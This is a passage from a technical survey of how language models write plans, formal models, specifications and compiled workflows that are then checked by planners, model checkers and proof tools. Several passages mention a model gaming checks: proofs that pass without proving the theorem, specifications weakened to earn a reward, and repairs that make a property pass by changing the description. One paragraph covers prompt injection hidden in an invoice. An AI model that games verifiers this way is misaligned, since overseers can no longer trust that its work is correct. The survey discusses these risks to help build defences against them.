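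A frozen program is also repeatable. Engineers deploy the same policy they tested, whereas the provider of a hosted language model may change the model. However, LMPlan's wrapper and some of its policies sometimes pick random actions, so getting the same plan twice requires fixing the random seed as well as the code.

People can also read the program. When Chen and colleagues examined the poor plans, they found that the policy sometimes chose unnecessary actions at random, undoing its earlier work. An engineer can fix such a fault in the code.

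An earlier paper, *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), makes the argument about cost most starkly. In 2023, several popular methods called a language model at each node of a search to propose the next states or judge how promising they were. *Thought of Search* proposes having the model write two Python functions instead: one that lists the possible next states, and one that tests whether a state is a goal. A person checks the code, and an ordinary search algorithm runs it.

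Katz and colleagues' tests included the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 needed an average of 2.2 exchanges with the user to produce both functions. The search then went through all 1,362 puzzles in 2 to 7 seconds, depending on the version of the code, or about as long as a single call to GPT-4. Katz and colleagues estimated that Tree of Thoughts, which calls a model during the search, would need around 102,000 calls for the same puzzles. For a set of small Blocksworld problems, they estimated that calling GPT-4 throughout the search would take 14 days and cost over $1,000.

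They also argued that calling a model to generate the next states makes little sense even apart from cost. Such a search is sound only if a symbolic check is applied to each proposed state, and that check may be enough to generate the states directly. This is a good argument against using a language model to work out which moves are legal, but not against using one to choose among legal moves, which is all LMPlan's policy does.

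Thought of Search therefore requires more trust in the generated code than LMPlan does. The generated code there defines the legal moves and the goal, so a mistake can produce an invalid solution or make the search miss a valid one. The code printed for the 24 Game can miss valid solutions because it tests whether the final number equals 24 exactly. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but standard floating-point arithmetic evaluates this to about 23.99999999999999, so the search would find no solution. This may be the one puzzle in the set that the experiments reported as unsolvable. A faulty policy in LMPlan can also miss solutions, but it can't make the wrapper accept an invalid plan as long as the code is isolated.

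### Proofs about the program itself

People and tools can also prove properties of fixed code, including the progress properties that the wrapper does not establish. LMPlan does not use this advantage.

*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write policies in a restricted rule language. A tool then certifies, once per domain, that no policy can run forever. For example, one rule might switch a fact on and reduce a counter, while another switches the fact off. Each rule can run again only after the other has run, and the counter can't go below zero, so the process must stop. Some rules also mark choices that the planner may need to undo, such as which box to push in Sokoban. With these policies, the planner solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than LAMA. An attempt can still end without a plan,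 because the certificate covers only termination.

In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-Sol write planning programs in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The model then had to prove that each program returns a valid plan for every starting state and goal that meet the stated constraints. They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 domains, in 9 to 54 minutes each. In the remaining domain, Transport, the program solved every test problem but the model could not complete the proof.

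The model wrote both the program and the proof, so Stein and colleagues had to guard against proofs that pass without establishing the theorem. They rejected code that could change the theorem's meaning, confirmed that its wording was intact, allowed only Lean's standard axioms and rechecked the finished file from scratch. These checks address the danger, raised earlier for AJPF, that a model revising its work until a tool accepts it will find a flaw in the tool.

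People still have to supply the constraints. For Spanner, these include having at least as many spanners as nuts, a path that never loops back, and nuts that all start out loose. If a real problem breaks one of these constraints, the theorem does not cover that problem, and the program may fail even though Lean has accepted the proof.

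## Formal models and specifications written by a language model: PAT-Agent and plan checking

AJPF checks the code that the agent will run, and in the Lean experiments people stated the theorem before the language model tried to prove it. A language model can also write the other inputs to a check, by turning an English description of a system into a formal model or an English requirement into a formula. These are design-time uses too, but here even a perfect checker can give a misleading result, because showing that A ∥ E ⊨ P is useful only if A matches the real system and P expresses the intended requirement.

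### From a description to a checked model

*PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes formal models from English. The tool uses PAT (the Process Analysis Toolkit), a model checker whose input language describes a system as processes that run side by side, perform events and change shared variables. The main example is a car with four processes: driver, key, door and motor.

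1. The user describes each process in English. The motor's description says that the engine turns on and off, the car starts and stops, driving uses fuel and the car can be refuelled.
2. Separately, the user states some properties and gives the answer that PAT should return for each, VALID or INVALID.
3. One language model (o3-mini) lists the constants, variables and actions. It also guesses conditions that the user left out, such as that the car can drive off only with the engine on and fuel in the tank. From these it writes a line-by-line plan in English.
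4. A second language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) turns the plan into PAT code, with the help of syntax notes and a similar worked example.
5. PAT checks the properties, and the tool compares the answers with the expected ones.
6. If an answer differs, the tool uses the trace from PAT to tell Claude which actions to change. It allows up to five rounds of repair.

Zuo and colleagues print three properties for the car:

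| Property | Expected answer | Answer for the first model |
|---|---|---|
| The system never reaches a state with no next event | VALID | VALID |
| The car can be locked with the key inside | INVALID | INVALID |
| The car can be driving with its owner outside | INVALID | VALID |

In the trace for the third property, the owner unlocks the car, gets in, starts the engine and gets out, and then the car drives off. PAT-Agent treats actions that come late in the trace or appear often as likely causes, so it starts with the driving action. For a violated safety property, it suggests tightening the action's condition, in this case by requiring the driver to be inside. For a progress property, it suggests loosening conditions.

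Whether this repair is useful depends on what the model is for. If engineers will build the car from the model, PAT has found a design flaw and the repair removes it. But if the model describes an existing car, that car may still drive off empty. The repair has then deleted a real behaviour from the description, and the property passes because the description is now wrong. PAT returns the same answer in both cases. The landing program checked with AJPF didn't have this problem, because repairing it changed the program that flies the aircraft.

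### What the 100% measures

Zuo and colleagues tested PAT-Agent on 40 systems with a total of 133 properties. They took 26 from PAT's own library, 8 from a set of exercises for another modelling language and 6 from a textbook.

| Method | Systems with every expected answer (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 19 |
| o3-mini alone | 21 |
| PAT-Agent before any repair | 30 |
| PAT-Agent after one round of repair | 31 |
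| PAT-Agent after two rounds | 35 |
| PAT-Agent after up to five rounds | 40 |

The paper's 100% verification success means that PAT gave the expected answer for every property of every system. In ordinary use, the user supplies both the properties and the expected answers. In the experiment, they came with the examples that Zuo and colleagues had prepared. A person therefore decides which properties to check, and the language model can't quietly drop one. But it does translate the properties into PAT's notation, so it could still define "driving with its owner outside" wrongly.

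The 100% score is less impressive than it sounds, because the same properties are used to guide the repair, decide when it stops and evaluate the result. The score means that the loop reached its stopping condition within five rounds every time. The models could still differ from their descriptions in ways the properties don't cover, and there were only about three properties per system.

The car's three properties do not rule out a model in which the car never moves. If the owner only opens and closes the door, the model still gives all three expected answers, like the landing program that waits forever. A loop that responds to safety violations by tightening conditions could gradually produce models like this. The user can prevent this by adding the property that the car can be driving, with VALID as the expected answer. A harder test of PAT-Agent would withhold some properties until the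 repairs were finished.

Zuo and colleagues also ran a user study in which 20 people modelled four systems. Half used PAT-Agent, and the other half could use anything else, including language models. The PAT-Agent group got 99.6% of their formal properties right, compared with 75% for the other group. The PAT-Agent group's models produced the correct result on 96.9% of the reference properties, compared with 66.3% for the other group's. The study is better evidence that the tool helps, although both groups were told the requirements in advance.

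### Plans as Kripke structures

People choose the properties in PAT-Agent, but in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) have a language model write both the formal model and the property. They start with English planning problems from the PlanBench benchmark. Each problem comes with a proposed plan, and the task is to decide whether the plan works.

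Given one worked example, the language model translates the problem and plan into a Kripke structure, the kind of labelled transition system defined at the start. It writes the structure in the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable with an initial value. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if its preconditions hold. An extra variable, `stage`, counts through the steps of the plan so that the actions happen in order. The property is `F goal`, which means the goal eventually holds.

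Suppose a plan loads a package onto a truck and drives it to another city, but the truck and the package start in different cities. In a correct translation, the loading rule requires them to be in the same city, so the package is never loaded and F goal fails. If the language model leaves out that condition, the package can be loaded anyway, and NuSMV reports that the plan works, which is true of the structure it was given.

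Checking F goal alone could accept an invalid plan. If an action's preconditions fail, its rule changes nothing, and `stage` presumably moves on. A plan with an impossible but unnecessary step would then still reach the goal and pass, even though every action in a valid plan must be applicable. To rule this out, the structure would need a variable `failed` that records any inapplicable action, and the property would have to be F goal ∧ G ¬failed.

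Ramani and colleagues compared this method with asking the language model directly whether the plan was valid. Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that were accepted, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | No usable result | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 translates, NuSMV checks | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
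| GPT-5 judges directly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o translates, NuSMV checks | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o judges directly | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |

The last four columns leave out the cases with no usable result. Counting those as errors would lower the accuracy of GPT-5 with NuSMV to about 89%. Both language models did better without the model checker, and GPT-5 took a third of the time. The advantage of translation is that an engineer can inspect the Kripke structure and find problems such as a missing precondition, which isn't possible with a bare "valid" from GPT-5.

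The F1 score compares NuSMV's verdicts with the correct ones. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a wrong structure will often produce the right verdict, so the 96.3% score doesn't measure how many plans GPT-5 translated correctly. Ramani and colleagues report that GPT-5 almost always wrote correct syntax, but they leave correct meaning to future work. They also found structures that passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

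### How often translations are right

Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their main evidence is that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

Both numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which a language model must write a problem file from a correct domain file and an English description of the problem. An algorithm then tests whether the result is equivalent to a reference file, allowing for different ways of writing the same problem. Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% could be solved, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after training on the task. Many of the errors had little to do with misunderstanding English. The models kept adding object types to domains that don't use them,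 probably because other published versions of those domains do.

These models are from 2024, and newer ones do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) uses about 60 Planetarium problems per condition, with up to two repairs per problem. The ranges cover prompts with and without a worked example.

| Language model | Correct meaning at first attempt | Correct meaning at the end |
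|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18–40% | 27–42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–97% | 93–98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97–98% | 100% |

The survey's figure is therefore out of date for the best models on this benchmark. The benchmark is easy, though, because the problems are small, the descriptions are generated from templates, and a correct domain file is supplied. Rosa and colleagues also tried PDDL 2.1, which adds time and quantities. GPT-5.5's files matched the reference in 7–13% of cases and Opus 4.7's in 22–25%, although almost all of both models' files were solvable. A match requires the same objects, facts, goals and optimisation target as the reference, but names can differ. A file can fail to match and still be faithful to the description, so these percentages can't be converted into an error rate.

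The results for temporal logic are more mixed. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a specialised system that wrote grammatical formulas 93.7% of the time and formulas with the right meaning 27.8% of the time. The general-purpose models it was compared with did worse, but they date from 2024. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), current models always or nearly always translated most of the requirements correctly. They had persistent trouble with a few, including one where several models often reversed the if-then.

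### A property that passes because nothing happens

Suppose an engineer wants this rule for the aircraft: if it lands among people, it first warned them. Write land for landing among people and warn for sending the warning. A correct formula is

(¬land U warn) ∨ G ¬land

Either no such landing happens until there has been a warning, or no such landing ever happens.

Suppose a language model writes the formal model of the aircraft and omits the transition from "descending" to "landed". The simulated aircraft then descends forever, so G ¬land is true on every trace and the property passes. It would pass even if the real aircraft could not warn anyone.

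The standard term for this is vacuity. According to the definition in *LASA* (2025), a system M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if M ⊨ φ and some part of φ makes no difference to the result. An engineer can test for this here by replacing warn with something that is never true. The first half of the formula becomes false, but the whole formula still passes, so the warning did not affect the result. The engineer could also just check whether EF land holds, meaning that the aircraft can land among people at all. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic vacuity detection to work by Beer and colleagues in 2001, and notes that commercial model checkers now routinely include it.

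Vacuous passes are common in specifications written by language models. Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *TLA+-Bench*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to write specifications in TLA+, a language for concurrent systems. Of 300 attempts, 30 passed the model checker. Nine of those 30 never left their initial state, and another nine checked only that variables held the right type of value, which left 12 that tested any real behaviour. (The low pass rate itself is harder to interpret, since most of the failures came from using different names from those in a configuration file that the models had not seen.)

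Bisharat and colleagues also report a stricter count of five. They replaced the property with TRUE, reran the checker and treated a pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. This count seems less useful because a specification that satisfies a real property should normally satisfy TRUE as well.

Someone still has to interpret a vacuity warning. An aircraft that always finds an empty site also never lands among people, so the rule about warnings is vacuous for a good reason. In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) handle the most extreme case cautiously, recording the result as inconclusive when their checker reports success without having checked any conditions.

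### Catching a wrong formula

Vacuity checks miss formulas that constrain the system in the wrong way. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, 86.2% of the outputs passed simpler automatic checks (they were grammatical, possible to satisfy and not trivially true), but only about a third as many had the right meaning.

For the rule about warnings, two plausible mistakes are F land → F warn, which loses the word "first", and F warn → F land, which reverses the if-then. An engineer can test a formula on short traces whose correct answers are obvious:

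| Trace | Should the rule allow it? | Correct formula | F land → F warn | F warn → F land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn, then land among people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Land among people, never warn | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Land among people, then warn | no | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| Warn, then land on an empty road | yes | yes | yes | **no** |

The wrong answers are in bold. Most people would think of the first two traces, which catch the reversed formula. Only the third catches the missing "first". Trace tests take little effort and can be read without knowing temporal logic, but they miss any mistake that the chosen traces don't expose.

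A second translation can supply the missing trace. If another language model translates the same sentence correctly, a solver can compare the two formulas and return a trace on which they disagree, in this case landing and then warning. The engineer only has to say whether the rule should allow that trace. This fails when both translations contain the same mistake. Several models reversed the same if-then, which suggests that language models' mistakes are not very independent. A second translation also can't settle an ambiguity in the English. Two models could agree that "warned them" means sending a radio message when the engineer meant a siren.

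Another option is to translate the formal text back into English. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one language model describe the formal text without seeing the original requirement, and a second compare the description with the requirement. In tests on contracts in Dafny, a language for verified programs, Dafny's verifier had accepted all 182 wrong contracts. Back-translation flagged 94.5% of them and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones. On mathematical statements in Lean, it missed 11.6% of the wrong ones.

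When the first model could see the requirement, the method caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the wrong texts, presumably because the description shifted towards what the model expected to find. With a stronger judge, however, the procedure added little. Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 91% to 95% across the four formal languages when it compared the requirement directly with the formal text. The errors in this benchmark are deliberate edits to short texts, so the method may do worse on a long specification whose parts interact.

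People can also review a formula clause by clause, which can reveal many errors. Amster and colleagues recount that researchers who read the specifications in one benchmark of verified code judged about a tenth of them too weak and another sixth badly translated. But a reviewer who works this way tends to check the clauses that are present and may miss those that are absent. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose specification says only that the output must be in increasing order. That clause is correct, but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, because no clause requires the output to contain the same items as the input. One way to look for missing clauses is to try to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification. The AlphaVerus system does this automatically, because a language model rewarded for verified code may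 otherwise learn to weaken the specification.

A language model can also infer the specification from the code instead of from an English description. Sun and colleagues warn that a contract inferred only from a function's body can include a bug as intended behaviour, so that the buggy code passes the check. Their tool also examines how the rest of the program calls the function, including what is checked before each call. This helps if the calling code correctly reflects what the function should do.

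All of these methods examine the formula, so they would not reveal that PAT-Agent's repaired car no longer matches a real one. Engineers can find such mismatches by comparing the formal model with recordings of the actual system. If a recording shows a real car driving off with its owner outside and the model has no such trace, the model is wrong, whatever PAT proved about it. The comparison can miss mismatches, because a real car may be able to do things that were never recorded.

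## Workflows compiled to code with some model calls left in: Compiled AI

PAT-Agent translates an English description once, and an engineer can inspect the result before relying on it. A company that processes invoices or medical charts receives new text every day, so nobody can inspect the interpretation of each document in advance. *Compiled AI*, a 2026 study by Geert Trooskens and colleagues at XY-Corp, which builds systems for this kind of work, tests how much of it a language model can turn into fixed code. If code alone can't handle a step, the finished workflow calls a language model for it. Such a workflow uses language models both at design time, to write the code, and at runtime.

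### Four stages of testing

A person describes the workflow in a structured text file. Software selects a tested template and modules for routine jobs such as database access, and a language model writes only the business logic, for example the rule for whether an insurer should pay for a drug. XY-Corp calls this step compilation. The assembled code then goes through four stages:

1. **Security.** Scanners look for known dangerous patterns and for passwords left in the code.
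2. **Syntax.** Other tools parse the code, check its types and measure its complexity.
3. **Execution.** The code runs on sample inputs in an isolated environment, with a time limit.
4. **Accuracy.** The software compares the outputs with known correct ones.

If a stage fails, the language model gets the error messages and writes the code again, up to five times.

The first two stages are static analysis, in which tools check the code for particular kinds of mistake without running it. The last two are tests. A pass means that the scanners found nothing and the code gave good enough answers on the samples. A workflow that handles every sample invoice but misreads amounts in a currency missing from the samples could pass all four stages. None of the stages is formal verification, which XY-Corp leaves to future work. AJPF would have explored every input that the environment model allows.

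The published pseudocode and the diagram in XY-Corp's code repository also differ on what happens after a rewrite. In the pseudocode, the new code moves on to the next stage, so code rewritten after failing the accuracy stage would go into service without another test. In the diagram, rewritten code starts again at the first stage, which is safer and probably closer to what the software does.

### Function calls

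XY-Corp first tested full compilation, with no model calls left in the finished code. The compiled code was correct for 384 of 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a system must turn a request into a call to a given function with the right arguments. The other 16 programs were valid and ran without errors but gave wrong answers, so only the accuracy stage caught them. XY-Corp describes the 384 as 100% reliable in execution. As with PAT-Agent's 100%, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the accuracy stage had already removed the programs that gave wrong answers.

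The compiled code always gave the same output for the same input, while direct calls to a language model set to pick its most probable tokens did so 95% of the time. Repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce, but it doesn't guarantee that the program is correct.

The savings depend on how often a workflow runs. Compiling one took 9,600 tokens, and a direct call took 552 per transaction, so compiling uses fewer tokens after about 17 transactions (9,600 ÷ 552). At 1,000 transactions, the compiled version had used 57 times fewer tokens. For a workflow that runs only once, compiling would use about 17 times as many tokens as a direct call.

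*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) found a later break-even point, after 31 to 50 runs. Its compiler builds workflows from records of an agent's successful runs on everyday phone tasks, such as moving an alarm and disabling the others. The workflows solved every new instance in the test and cost 98 times less per run than the agent.

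### Invoices

The second test used 5,680 invoices from DocILE, a benchmark for extracting information from business documents. The key fields include the invoice number, date and total, and the line items are the individual goods and services listed.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Fixed code that calls a language model for extraction | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
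| Direct call to a language model | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

The fixed rules were regular expressions, which search for patterns of characters. They did worst on customer names (10.1%) and amounts of money (9.2%). Names have no characteristic pattern. Amounts are hard because an invoice usually contains several, and a rule has to pick out the total from the prices, tax and subtotals.

Putting the model inside fixed code did not change the accuracy of the key fields, one in five of which was wrong either way. It improved the accuracy of line items and cut the time for a typical invoice by more than half. But about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, which raised the mean time to 10.3 seconds and the longest to about three minutes.

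Regular expressions are a weak baseline. The 59.7-point gap in key fields shows that these rules could not replace interpretation, but not that the extraction needs a large language model, because a smaller model trained on labelled invoices might do much better than the rules. We would still need a way to know whether that smaller model had read a new invoice correctly.

### An insurance decision

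XY-Corp also gives an example from health insurance. Some drugs require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve the treatment before agreeing to pay. The example concerns GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity. A language model reads the patient's chart and fills in four fields:

- whether the patient has a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes;
- the latest A1C result, a measure of blood sugar;
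- body-mass index (BMI);
- whether the treatments that the insurer wants patients to try first have failed.

Fixed code then makes the decision. Write d for the diabetes flag, b for BMI and s for the failure of earlier treatments. The rule is

approve ⇔ d ∨ (b ≥ 30 ∧ s)

An engineer could prove that the code follows this rule for every possible record. BMI has many possible values, but the code only tests whether it is at least 30, which leaves 2³ = 8 cases. Five lead to approval and three to denial.

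Now suppose a patient with a BMI of 27 has no diabetes, but the chart includes the note "mother has type 2 diabetes". The language model misreads this and sets d to true. The record passes the schema (the list of fields and their permitted types) because "true" is a permitted value. The code approves the drug and returns the diabetes diagnosis as the reason. The proof remains correct because the code applied the rule to the record it received.

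The patient should get the decision that the rule gives for the record a careful clinician would extract from the chart, but the workflow applies the rule to the record the model extracts. The proof is about the rule and does not establish that the two records match. Some mismatches, such as recording a BMI of 34 as 36, never change the decision. A wrong diabetes flag changes it for every patient who does not also qualify through BMI and earlier treatments.

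As with the cruise-control agent's sensors, engineers have to measure how often the input is wrong. For the insurer, this means comparing the model's records with clinicians' records on a sample of charts, and repeating the comparison when the model or the style of the charts changes. XY-Corp acknowledges that schema checks miss values that are well formed but invented, and that its evaluation does not show how such errors develop over a long deployment.

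The specification in the example requires a BMI between 10 and 100, which would rule out impossible values. The printed code doesn't check this. It checks the range of the A1C result, which plays no part in the decision. Unless the extraction step checks BMI separately, the code would approve a patient whose earlier treatments had failed if a lost decimal point turned a BMI of 28.5 into 285. Trying to prove that the code approves only records with a BMI in the required range would expose this fault.

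Fixed code can also limit the damage from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the language model in a document. Such text in an invoice could cause the model to return a false total. But if the extraction call has no access to tools and the code treats the model's answer as data, the hidden text cannot make the workflow add or skip a step.

### Other ways to divide the work

Three other systems leave the language model in different places. They come from *PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026), *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), and *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a compiler called ARTIC.

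| System | Who writes the workflow | Model calls while the workflow runs | Checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled AI | A language model, from a structured specification | None, or only for steps such as extraction | Security patterns, syntax, types and sample tests |
| PlanCompiler | A language model, by choosing ready-made steps | None | Seven checks on how the steps fit together |
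| Blueprint First | Experts, sometimes starting from a model's draft | For limited tasks such as explaining a crash | A trial run and human review |
| ARTIC | A language model, from a procedure in English | For most steps | Syntax, availability and types of inputs, and simulated cases |

PlanCompiler restricts the model the most. For each task, the model chooses from 25 ready-made steps, such as reading a spreadsheet or filtering rows, and supplies their settings. A validator then checks that:

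- every step exists;
- every connection joins steps in the plan;
- the output type of each step matches the input type of the next;
- there are no loops;
- no step is left unconnected;
- every step after the first has exactly one input;
- every required setting is present.

If the plan passes, ordinary software assembles the program from templates.

This approach completed 278 of 300 data-processing tasks, compared with 202 for GPT-4.1 and 187 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they wrote Python freely. The validator rejected nine of the 22 failures because of mismatched types, usually where the model had confused an open database connection with a database file. The other 13 passed every check and ran without errors but gave the wrong output. In these tasks, the model counted rows in groups with a database query instead of the ready-made step the plan should have used, and the resulting column did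 not have the required name, `count`. The validator checks only that the query setting is present, and the setting accepts any text. For the same reason, a filter for salaries above 4,000 would pass when the user had asked for 40,000.

The comparison somewhat favours PlanCompiler. About 45% of GPT-4.1's failures came from naming a column of counts something other than `count`, the name PlanCompiler's counting step always uses. Harikumar also designed the benchmark around PlanCompiler's available steps. The failures still show clearly what the structural checks can catch, which does not include a wrong counting method or filter value.

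Blueprint First, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, uses expert-approved code to set the order of steps. One of its workflows diagnoses Java servers that have run out of memory. The diagnosis includes copying the server's memory to a file, which freezes the server for a while, so the workflow does not make the copy until the server has left the pool that handles users' requests. Incidents that involved copying the memory of a server still in use fell from about six a quarter to none after Alibaba added this guard. A language model suggests the cause and a remedy, but an engineer reviews the report before anyone acts on it.

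The guard checks a safety property at runtime. A model checker could go further and prove that every path through the workflow reaches the check before the copying step, though it would also need the assumption that the server does not rejoin the pool between the check and the copy. Qiu and colleagues do not report such a proof.

Their results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips, suggest that code helps mostly with the rules that someone has written into it. In these tests, the code enforced many commonsense constraints, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting the same restaurant twice. The system met all the commonsense constraints in 54% of plans, compared with 31% for ATLAS, a system of cooperating language-model agents that used the same underlying model. For requirements stated in the user's request, such as a budget, the figures were 39% and 42%. Qiu and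 colleagues acknowledge that adding checks for these requirements should help. (They also report only 11 violations of commonsense constraints in 1,000 plans. This cannot be a complete count, because 46% of the plans broke at least one.)

ARTIC leaves the most work to the language model. It turns a written procedure into steps, each with a declared list of the information it reads and produces. Fixed code passes this information along and chooses the next step, but language models carry out most of the steps. One static check covers points where two branches meet. For example, if a procedure retrieves a patient's medical record only when the patient is at high risk, but a later step uses the record for everyone, the checker reports that the record is missing on the low-risk path.

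ARTIC tests whether the workflow matches the original procedure by asking language models to simulate both on the same invented cases and comparing the results. In one case, an unqualified person refers a patient who otherwise meets the criteria. The simulation showed that the compiled workflow, unlike the procedure, checked that there was a referral but not who sent it. The test is useful, but its result depends on how the models interpret the procedure, and they may misinterpret it in the same way.

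### Choosing what to compile

XY-Corp recommends compiling the whole workflow if it is predictable and every step has a well-typed answer. If the order of steps is known but some of them require understanding a text, it recommends compiling the order and calling a model for those steps. It reserves open-ended agents for cases where the system has to discover the workflow while it runs.

The ARTIC experiments support keeping model calls for steps that require interpretation. Xu, Guo and colleagues also had a coding agent turn the procedures directly into Python. The agent could include model calls, but its programs often relied on simple methods such as keyword search. The table gives the share of cases solved in four of the 11 domains, with a small model (GLM-4.7-Flash) carrying out the steps.

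| Domain | Following the English text | Directly written code | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient intake | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Medical referrals | 48% | 12% | 88% |
| Checking business identities | 48% | 66% | 64% |
| Warehouse inspection | 52% | 50% | 50% |

Simple code was enough for patient intake, but it failed badly on medical referrals, where the system has to weigh evidence from a patient's records. Checking business identities was difficult for every method. Under the task's instructions, the reader must use experience to tell an employee's typing error from a made-up business name. ARTIC can put that decision in a separate step with the right inputs, but a model still has to make it.

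However, fixing the order of steps does not always help, even when the order is known. In warehouse inspection, a larger model (Qwen3-235B) solved 80% of cases by following the English text and only 50% with ARTIC's workflow. A compiled workflow can lose part of the original procedure or prevent a capable model from correcting a bad step. Engineers should therefore compare it with the uncompiled version, especially when they change models.

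A task with a "well-typed answer" can still be hard to reduce to code. The diabetes flag has one of the simplest possible types, yet setting it correctly requires understanding the chart. Code can do this only if someone can write a rule that gets from the input to the right answer. A short program could set the flag from a reliable diagnosis code, but if the chart has only a doctor's notes, a person or a model has to interpret them.

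García-Carrasco and colleagues divide workflow steps into three kinds: EXECUTE steps run ordinary code, DECIDE steps have a model pick from a list of permitted answers, and GENERATE steps have a model write freely. One of their three task families needed no model calls after compilation, while the others needed a few DECIDE steps per run. The workflow engine rejects any answer that is not on the list, but it accepts a wrong answer that is. They note that validating a workflow's structure "does not make the workflow correct".

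XY-Corp's rule ignores the consequences of a wrong interpretation. An accountant can correct an invoice total later, but a patient denied a drug may go without treatment in the meantime. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) uses a more cautious rule when compiling workflows from records of an agent's past runs. If the records do not settle the details of an irreversible action, the compiler hands the task over instead of producing a workflow. It did not compile one of the paper's two example tasks for this reason. The workflow for the other task, which requests money through a payment app, passed 15 of 21 tests on cases the compiler had not seen. When a test needed a branch missing from the earlier runs, the workflow stopped and asked for help instead of sending the request.

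The advice to use agents for open-ended tasks is the least tested part of the rule, since neither of XY-Corp's experiments included such a task. Qiu and colleagues tried 30 tasks from ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. Their fixed procedures solved 57% in one set of runs, compared with 43% for ReAct, a standard method in which a language model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. The fixed procedures failed on tasks about growing plants and genetics, which require discoveries that whoever writes the procedure cannot anticipate, but ReAct failed on those tasks too.

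## An agent that requests new plans while it runs: JaKtA

When a workflow compiled by TraceCompiler reaches a case that its code does not cover, it stops and requests help. A BDI agent has a similar problem when it has no applicable plan. In most BDI systems, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) note in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, programmers write the plans in advance, so a goal without a suitable plan fails. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues (2025) had the agent request new plans from a language model at runtime and add them to its library, so the plans stay in its program. They built this into JaKtA, a BDI programming language embedded in Kotlin.

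### How the agent gets a plan

JaKtA agents can request plans in two ways. In on-demand generation, the programmer puts a `generate_plan` action in a plan's body, so anyone reading the library can see where requests will happen. In reactive generation, the interpreter requests a plan whenever an event has no applicable one. If the request succeeds, the agent continues as though it had always had the plan; otherwise, the goal fails as it would have without plan generation.

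The prompt contains:

- the goal and what it means;
- the goals, beliefs and actions that the agent can use;
- its current goals, beliefs and plans;
- the purpose of the request and the constraints on the answer;
- an explanation of BDI agents and their plan syntax;
- general advice, such as to break the task down and reuse known goals.

Programmers have to supply short English descriptions, for example that `obstacle(Dir)` means there is an obstacle in direction `Dir`. Actions in this kind of language, unlike those in PDDL, have no formal preconditions or effects, so the language model has to work out what an action does from its name and description.

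An ordinary parser turns the answer into plans, which should meet four constraints:

1. No two of them have the same trigger and the same condition.
2. They reuse goals and beliefs that the agent already knows, where these help.
3. They may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
4. They use only actions that the agent already has.

A program could enforce the rules about duplicates and unknown actions by comparing names. Ciatto and colleagues put the constraints in the prompt and leave validating and verifying the generated plans to future work.

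### Reaching home

Their example is a robot on a grid that can see the eight squares around it. It has the goal of reaching home, but home is out of sight and it has no plan for getting there. They give three plans as a good answer, all triggered by the goal of reaching an object:

| Plan | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | The object is in the robot's own square | Nothing |
| p2 | The object is in a neighbouring square | Moves there |
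| p3 | The object is out of sight | Gets a direction from the goal `?random_free_dir`, moves one square that way and tries again |

The plans would work for any object, because they use a variable instead of naming home.

The goal `?random_free_dir` is an invention, so the agent has no plan for it and has to make a second request, which returns:

```
p4  +?random_free_dir(Dir) : free(Dir) ∧ Dir ≠ here.
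```

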